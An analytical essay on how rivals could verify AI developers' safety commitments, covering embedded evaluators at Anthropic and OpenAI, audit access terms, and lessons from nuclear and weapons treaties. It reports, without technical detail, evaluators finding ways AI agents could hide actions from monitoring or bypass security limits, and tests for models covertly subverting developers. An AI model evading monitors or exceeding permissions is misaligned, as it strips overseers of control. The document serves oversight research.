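A judge can order a company to hand over internal documents, make its managers answer questions under oath, and punish anyone who refuses, lies or destroys evidence. A verifier working under a voluntary agreement has none of these powers. It sees only what the company agreed to show it, and if the company refuses a request, the most it can do is report the refusal.

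A legal investigation can demand extensive records of employees' safety concerns. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce all documents about those concerns. OpenAI must include drafts and earlier versions, list anything its lawyers withhold, and explain who destroyed any missing document and why. A verifier with these records could trace almost any written concern.

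But this demand came from an attorney general, not a court. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the demand states no penalty. California's complaint suggests that a company can answer a subpoena without revealing much. If a company resists, the state has to ask a court to enforce its demand.

Legal force may also discourage employees from raising concerns in writing if they expect the government to collect their names, even though Alabama and 14 other states had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. An assessor who wants honest survey answers has to promise that nobody will learn who said what. An assessor can also visit before anything goes wrong and return every year, while a lawsuit covers only the conduct in dispute.

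OpenAI has agreed to let in outside assessors, and ITPro lists Transluce, Goodfire, Apollo Research and METR. Their tasks cover how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and safeguards work, but not whether staff feel able to object to a launch.

### Whether an agreement should cover culture

One view is that safety culture is too subjective for an agreement between rivals. It has no unit or threshold, and competent assessors can disagree about the same company. Penalties for a poor score would also teach staff to give the answers assessors want. When GAO recommended in 2004 that the NRC find a way to detect early signs of declining safety at a plant, the NRC replied that getting involved in the relevant parts of a company's operations would cross into managing the company. GAO answered that the NRC could look for changes in a company's approach to safety without telling it how to run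 the plant.

The opposing view is that culture determines whether a company keeps all its other commitments. A verifier relies on the developer's staff to write down failed tests and report incidents they could have hidden. The NRC told GAO that it had to rely heavily on plant owners for complete and accurate information. The NRC has inspectors permanently on site, so an outsider who visits an AI developer a few times a year would have to rely on the company even more.

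Both views are persuasive. Culture is too vague to justify a penalty, but it is a good guide to how closely a verifier should inspect everything else. The NRC's rating of Davis-Besse shows the risk of a regulator inspecting less closely because it trusts a company. Signatories could agree that warning signs, such as a wide gap between managers' and employees' answers, would lead only to more inspections. Managers would still have some reason to influence the answers, but less than if the company faced a fine.

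An agreement can require some parts of a good safety culture because they leave records. It could require the developer to answer every safety concern in writing within 14 days, give a named person outside the product team the power to stop a release, and let the verifier choose which past concerns to trace. These rules would mainly protect people's ability to speak up. The consultants at Davis-Besse warned that being able to speak up doesn't guarantee a good safety culture, and that many people at the plant, including senior managers, confused the two. A developer could comply with all of these rules without acting on any of the concerns.

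## What access inspectors need, and on what terms

Most checks on tests, safeguards, security and culture need access that only the developer can grant. A verifier that reads ten documents the company picked and one that searches the company's files may both report no breach, but the second report is much stronger evidence of compliance. The parties should therefore agree on the terms of access before the first inspection and publish them with every finding.

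### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level shows how much the audit relied on the company's honesty, and therefore how much the auditor can conclude.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier developers |
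| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Also how the company as a whole handles its risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions that the auditor hasn't checked | The same across a wider range of systems and processes, though deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold up even if the company were dishonest | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

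Suppose a developer promises to test every model for 30 days before its staff start using it. At AAL-1, an auditor might compare the company's test reports with its list of internal releases to check that the dates are consistent with the promise. At AAL-2, the auditor could also examine the systems that run internal models and ask engineers when they first used each model. Neither audit would reliably catch a company that kept one model off every list. To rule that out, the auditor would also have to account for the company's chips, as it would under a compute cap.

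Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots to make the top two levels possible. Until that work succeeds, an auditor can't rule out deception by a determined signatory.

### How the terms have changed since GPT-4

According to OpenAI, outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. At first they had few rights. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to say it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect a release.

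By May 2026, METR had published a report on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. That summer, OpenAI tried something closer to an inspection. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to attack the system it uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices it issued them stayed in the building.

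Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are best known. The details of METR's arrangement come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

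| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Systems and documents | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, including versions saved during training; some training data and source code; monitoring records | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; selected tests; transcripts; safety case documents |
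| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI keeps back for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | People OpenAI has approved in advance; it must know before a substantive talk with anyone else | No interviews among the published terms |
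| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results from internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can question in public | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; Transluce can say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's terms are the most generous at Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is now in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and the deepest access.

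### Scope, systems and documents

An audit's scope determines which failures a verifier can find. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, between them, to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's first four pilots focus on unintended behaviour, in particular whether models deceive people, evade monitoring or work against their developers. All four could end with no problems found, even if nobody had checked whether a thief could copy the weights or whether customers could get past a filter on biological weapons.

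OpenAI calls this a first phase, and it is a sensible place to start after a summer of runaway agents. But ITPro reports that OpenAI also says the pilots support its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord, which covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as well.

A narrow scope does make it easier to reach a definite answer. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers.
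2. Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
3. The models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Evidence could refute any of these. A general request to assess whether OpenAI's models are safe would give Apollo more freedom but make it harder for its readers to hold it accountable.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for. But a team assigned to that run might never hear of another little-used research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An agreement could address this by letting the verifier choose runs from a complete list.

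A similar question is who chooses the documents inspectors see. The most useful are often those staff wrote before they knew an auditor would read them, including messages to each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of OpenAI's assessors can see its internal Slack, the messaging service staff use to discuss their work. Her criticism appears in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report.

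Companies have reason to be cautious about giving access, because information that matters for safety can also matter to competitors. NDTV cites a person familiar with talks between evaluators and developers as saying that this overlap causes disputes and redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see certain material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled conditions.

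Even with such arrangements, a company will refuse some requests. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this reveals no company secrets, and every agreement could include it. A reader who learns that the verifier asked for the monitoring logs and didn't get them can judge how much to trust the finding about monitoring.

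### Conversations with staff

Documents seldom record tests that nobody ran, so a verifier also needs to talk to people. If the company chooses those people, it can influence what the verifier learns. Suppose 30 people worked on a training run, three of them know that someone skipped a safety check, and the company approves eight of the 30 for interview. If it picks the eight at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them knows about the skipped check. But a company that wants to hide the skipped check can leave out all three people who know about it.

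Apollo's terms include a list of this kind. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps when the assessors know whom to ask for, but it does little for an engineer who wants to report a problem without managers finding out, especially since the dismissals in October.

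A second rule bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitor's records, and if it finds one, it doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation. If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI, which might then be able to guess who talked. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

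The rule has a defensible purpose. People misremember things and an offhand remark is weak evidence, so any careful auditor would look for a second source. But auditors normally decide for themselves when the evidence is good enough, while under this rule, whether the public hears what was said can depend on the company's confirmation.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The day before Anthropic announced this, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An agreement between rivals should probably include a right to such interviews, let the verifier pick the interviewees from a full staff list, and protect anyone who approaches the verifier unprompted.

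### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and NDTV reports that experts doubt the independence of reviewers appointed in this way. Letting companies choose can bias the results even when every auditor is honest. Suppose three competent auditors each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, independently of each other. A company that must accept an assigned auditor has a 50% chance of escaping detection, but one that can quietly hire all three and publish the most favourable report has an 88% chance.

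Brundage and colleagues would limit this practice through standard terms that stop companies from shopping around, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The first embedded evaluators have handled payment differently. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's updates list about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could withstand losing any one company's goodwill. But the companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers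 the computing, devices and workspace.

Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. The company, which analyses what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. OpenAI may still benefit greatly from Goodfire's help, but a rival would be unwise to treat Goodfire's findings as an audit.

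A company can also influence an evaluation by vetting the evaluators. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company with valuable secrets needs this kind of screening, but it could also exclude a known critic, so an agreement should require the company to explain any refusal to an outside party.

### Publication, redaction and disputes

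A verifier's findings are useful to the other signatories only if it can share them. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. NDTV's source said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

Redactions do less harm when readers know about them. In the summer pilot on OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose that it had. A reader of the summary can't tell whether a missing topic was unimportant, never examined or redacted.

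Apollo, Transluce and METR (in its work at Anthropic) all have the right to discuss redactions. METR's right is the strongest because it can publicly dispute whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. The grounds for redacting METR's work are also narrower. UA.News reports that they include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, while OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything the team learns on site.

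Transluce accepted another restriction that will matter more as companies keep stronger models to themselves. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. Its full findings, including these results, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a bad result, but OpenAI's competitors would never see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators receive unredacted reports in some cases. An agreement could name a body to receive them on behalf of all the signatories.

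When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the question goes first to the team's contact at the company, then to OpenAI executives and the same committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, but nobody outside OpenAI can overrule it. At Anthropic, too, METR's main remedy is to complain in public.

That may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation, but signatories to an agreement need something firmer. They could appoint an arbitrator with security clearance, who would have a week to rule on any disputed document. They could also agree to treat a claim as unverified if the company withholds the evidence for it, so that companies could still protect their secrets but would get no credit for those claims.

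### OpenAI's September pledge

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November pilots fall well short of that pledge. Von Arx points to their narrow scope and says only two of the four groups really seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the pledge an overpromise that the company wants to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks all four groups are good choices, but he agrees that the pilots don't meet the pledge. He finds it telling that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

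OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that it will share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed on a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't finalised the details.

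On the terms published so far, the critics are right about the pledge. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but Transluce has none, and it says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI's reply gives reasons for starting small but doesn't show that it has done what Altman promised. OpenAI may still keep the promise later.

The dispute also shows that a term of access can easily become as vague as any other safety commitment. Employees of an AI company don't all see the same things, and few can see everything. Anthropic avoided some of this difficulty by comparing METR's access to that of its own risk assessment teams. A verifier can check this by comparing the permissions on a METR laptop with those of someone on such a team.

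### What the evaluators have found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice in 2026, with very different levels of access. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from AI speeding up AI research was low. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the wide gaps between its answer options. METR could show that the argument was weak, but it couldn't say how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

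From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR examine data on training and compute, see test scores for unreleased models, and interview researchers. METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, as measured on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

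Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, were an important part of the evidence. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes all three as better than anything the public has seen. Anyone who plotted only the public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed.

Outsiders learned less from the headline number than the press coverage suggested. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own report on its Haiku 5.5 model had already given a 1.7-times speed-up, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. The difference is well within the margin of error. Access mattered more for finding the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change,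 and estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, which it could do only because it had inside access. It said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

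Eleven weeks of privileged access gave the public a much better estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress, but still left room for honest disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, which concerns AI compressing two years of progress into one. In its August report, the company said it hadn't. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report and the policy and thought Anthropic probably had. METR's range runs from well below a twofold speedup to well above it. The comparison period matters too, because Anthropic's February wording referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, while METR measured against a later period and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

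Readers also can't check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. METR could at least publish its overall conclusions freely. In uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of its summary, METR says that it lists the important evidence in a table and marks what it could and couldn't discuss, but that the public still has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

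In METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI, the two researchers found a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get round security limits and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the repairs. The terms of an inspection should include a return visit to check them.

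McCandlish said that METR's study of the speed-up began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included nothing from the six embedded staff. The findings so far therefore come from earlier, more limited arrangements, and it is too soon to tell how much more evaluators will learn under the new terms.

### Six people to a company

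Anthropic compared its arrangement, which gives independent researchers employee-level access, to bank regulation, in which permanent inspectors work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responded that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with this access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

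A rough calculation supports him. If each of the six reads 20 transcripts a day for 60 working days, together they will read 7,200, about 5% of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July to find its three break-ins. If each break-in appeared in a single run, a random 5% would have only about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. The team can ask AI tools to read the rest, but then it has to check the tools, and it may be using a model from the company it is inspecting.

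A small team can find flaws. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and two people did the same at OpenAI in the summer. Six people are probably enough to find embarrassing flaws at a careless company, but far too few to certify that a company is careful. Their reports should list the areas they didn't inspect.

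Having inspectors on site also guarantees little, since the NRC had staff at Davis-Besse full-time while acid ate into the reactor lid. Those inspectors worked for a regulator that could order the plant to close, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and the company could let the arrangement lapse.

Signatories also need to trust the verifier with their secrets. Reuters found, according to The Straits Times, that companies worry evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the worry is plausible, and separate teams that can't see each other's files would be a reasonable condition. Verifiers can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators that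 hold more sensitive material should meet stricter security requirements, but few small non-profits can defend themselves against a foreign intelligence agency.

Relying so heavily on METR is a weakness. It produced the study of Anthropic's speed-up, reviewed the company's risk reports, tested both companies' monitoring and investigated the Hugging Face attack, so a blind spot in its methods may affect all of these findings. Signatories could reduce this risk by sending a second team to repeat part of the work without seeing the first team's conclusions.

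Someone also has to judge the verifiers. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The new body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who fell short. The White House Accord creates neither, so a company that reads a clean report on a competitor has to assess the auditor's competence and independence for itself.

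## Can process agreements hold without intrusive inspection?

Companies restrict what assessors may see, and states guard their secrets even more closely. If rivals can trust a process standard only when inspectors can go anywhere, few parties will sign one. Governments have faced this problem before, in treaties on nuclear material, reactors, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Some of these treaties rely on inspectors, and others on states' own reports.

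### Nuclear material and reactor safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It measures the material in "significant quantities". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* describes one as the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium. In 1977, advisers also gave the agency target figures for how soon its inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they could raise a false alarm. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that these were provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. Even so, an inspector who can't account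 for 2 kg of plutonium knows that this is a quarter of a significant quantity.

The agency's conclusions still depend on access. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. A verifier of a compute cap would face the same gap between the chips a signatory lists and the chips it has.

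The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, concerns how well countries run their nuclear power plants, so it resembles a process standard. It has no inspectors. ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that each country reports every three years on how it has kept its commitments. The other parties read the reports, send written questions and discuss the answers in Vienna.

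The Convention on Nuclear Safety's latest meeting ended in April 2026. Its *Summary Report* (2026) records that 13 of the 98 parties filed no report, 11 filed late, and 33 asked no written questions. The missing reports matter less because none of those 13 parties has a nuclear power plant, but China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, filed late. The parties also provided real scrutiny, sending 5,481 written questions, of which only 79 went unanswered.

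But the reviewers only list good practices, challenges and suggestions, and don't decide whether a country is in breach. Small groups of countries agree each review by consensus, which probably softens criticism. The groups evaluated countries differently, even though the parties had introduced checklists to prevent this. The parties also couldn't agree on who should report on Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected Russia's attempt to do so and warned that reporting by a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant could undermine the whole peer review.

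Counting nuclear material can support a finding against a state, while peer review of reactor safety mostly produces advice. That advice may still be useful, because a country that runs its reactors carelessly endangers itself first and gains no lead over its neighbours. An AI developer that skimps on testing can get ahead of its rivals, so it has more reason to write a flattering report. A three-year review cycle would also be far too slow, since a developer might replace its main model several times between meetings.

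The comparison between plutonium and compute is also imperfect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from MIRI, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, the 8 kg threshold would have to drop to about 300 grams within three years.

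### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague watch states destroy their declared stocks and visit civilian chemical plants. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states agreed to the convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. In 2023, the organisation confirmed that the last declared stocks had been destroyed. But undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, yet the organisation's investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

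The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to launch it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States was suspicious but had no right to send inspectors. It could have complained to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

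Negotiators spent years drafting a system of declarations and visits for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Harack and colleagues give a similar explanation for the convention's lack of inspectors. The same laboratory work can serve defence or attack, so inspectors would have to look closely at the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets. The great powers also thought a secret violation unlikely to threaten their security seriously, partly because they had nuclear weapons. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) shows the parties still discussing text on compliance and verification in February 2026, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists another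 session for 7–11 December.

Process standards for AI are more like the Biological Weapons Convention. The evidence is often small, a few people may hold all of it, and careless work can look much like careful work. This helps explain why *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Wasil's draft, borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead.

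AI differs from biological weapons in two important ways. Training a frontier model takes a large number of chips, which verifiers can look for, whereas a secret weapons laboratory can be small. Governments also accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspectors partly because they didn't expect to lose much if somebody cheated. Governments that expect AI to decide which country is strongest would want far more assurance.

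### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Rivals could both gain by agreeing to end an expensive arms race, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully account for this, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect. States hold back from inspections because inspectors may learn more than whether the state is complying. A team that visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

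Coe and Vaynman build a model in which one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. They measure monitoring by the chance that it reveals a violation. An agreement has to meet two conditions, one for each side, and it is possible only if

lowest monitoring that deters cheating ≤ highest monitoring that is safe to allow

The safe limit is the point beyond which the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If a rival needs inspections with a 70% chance of catching a violation, and the inspected state is safe up to 80%, any level between the two will work. If inspections become dangerous at 50%, no level will work, even if both sides are sincere. The lowest acceptable level rises if cheating would bring larger or faster gains, and falls if rivals can respond quickly. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether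 a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

They test the idea on several historical cases:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could see it.
- The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so only inspectors could have checked, and Britain feared they would reveal how few supplies it had. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the wider dilemma that states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.
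- Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had spies in inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and the mistake contributed to the 2003 war.
- In talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides reached the INF Treaty in 1987 after the Americans had devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but no technical details of the permitted ones.

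The missile talks are the best evidence, because the same two states negotiated over the same weapons twice within a few years and got different results after changing the inspections. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two negotiations and relations improved, which may also explain the different results. The Iraqi case is a reason not to treat an AI company's refusals as proof of guilt.

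### Which secrets lie next to the evidence

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when a violation is small and easy to disguise, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. These conditions vary a lot between the commitments an AI developer might make.

| Commitment | What a verifier needs to see | What else it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips held | Buildings, chip counts, power use | Where the chips are and how much capacity the developer has |
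| Limit on each training run | Records of work, with some of it repeated | Algorithms and weights, unless the check runs on a sealed system |
| Good evaluations | The model without safeguards, logs, the testers' methods | What unreleased models can do, and how the developer gets the best from them |
| Strong safeguards | Filters and the attacks that beat them | Ways past the filters |
| Strong security | Network plans and unrepaired flaws | Ways to steal the model |
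| Good safety culture | Staff messages and private interviews | Almost anything the staff discuss |

Training methods are especially hard to show inspectors safely because a rival that understands an idea can use it immediately, whereas a spy who sees a stealth aircraft still has to build one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If an inspector leaked a similar advance, a competitor could gain about two years of progress without buying more chips. Anthropic was concerned about this kind of loss when it removed most of the best evidence from METR's study of the company's speed-up.

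Inspecting security raises the same difficulty that worried the British in the 1930s, because an audit of a developer's defences also records their weaknesses. The commitment a hostile state would most like to see checked, that nobody can steal the model weights, is therefore among the most dangerous to open to inspection.

Rivals can't avoid the trade-off by watching from a distance, as they did with battleships. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't reliably use their own intelligence gathering to verify that others follow rules on developing and using AI. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, let alone whether anyone tested the result properly.

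The trade-off between intrusive inspection and protecting company secrets is easier to manage when all the signatories are in one country. A national regulator that inspects both Anthropic and OpenAI isn't competing with either of them, and it can prosecute an inspector who sells secrets. Companies would still worry about leaks. American and Chinese developers share no such regulator, so an agreement between them would face the full trade-off.

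### Designs that need less access

A neutral inspector could see everything and tell the other parties only whether the signatory had complied. Coe and Vaynman say that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but that states may doubt the inspector's impartiality or fear that a rival will plant spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. The approach can work, since the IAEA publishes conclusions about states without publishing everything its inspectors know.

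An inspector's verdict is most useful when the rule is precise, because the other parties can't examine the reasons for the verdict. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer tests well. The inspector always approves good testing but also approves half of all poor testing. After a favourable verdict, the rival should be about 89% confident that the developer tests well. But the rival can't calculate this without knowing how often the inspector approves poor testing, and the verdict doesn't include that.

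Another option is to run the tests on a sealed system. The secure chips described earlier could do this for a single model. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a data centre that both sides have inspected and that runs code both have approved. The developer's weights and the verifier's questions would stay hidden, and only agreed results would come out. Together with special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, this facility could let states check rules about AI computing at scale. Harack and colleagues don't think states could verify such rules today, but expect that they could after about five years of serious effort, even assuming that training can be spread over many sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that militaries will use AI for secret work.

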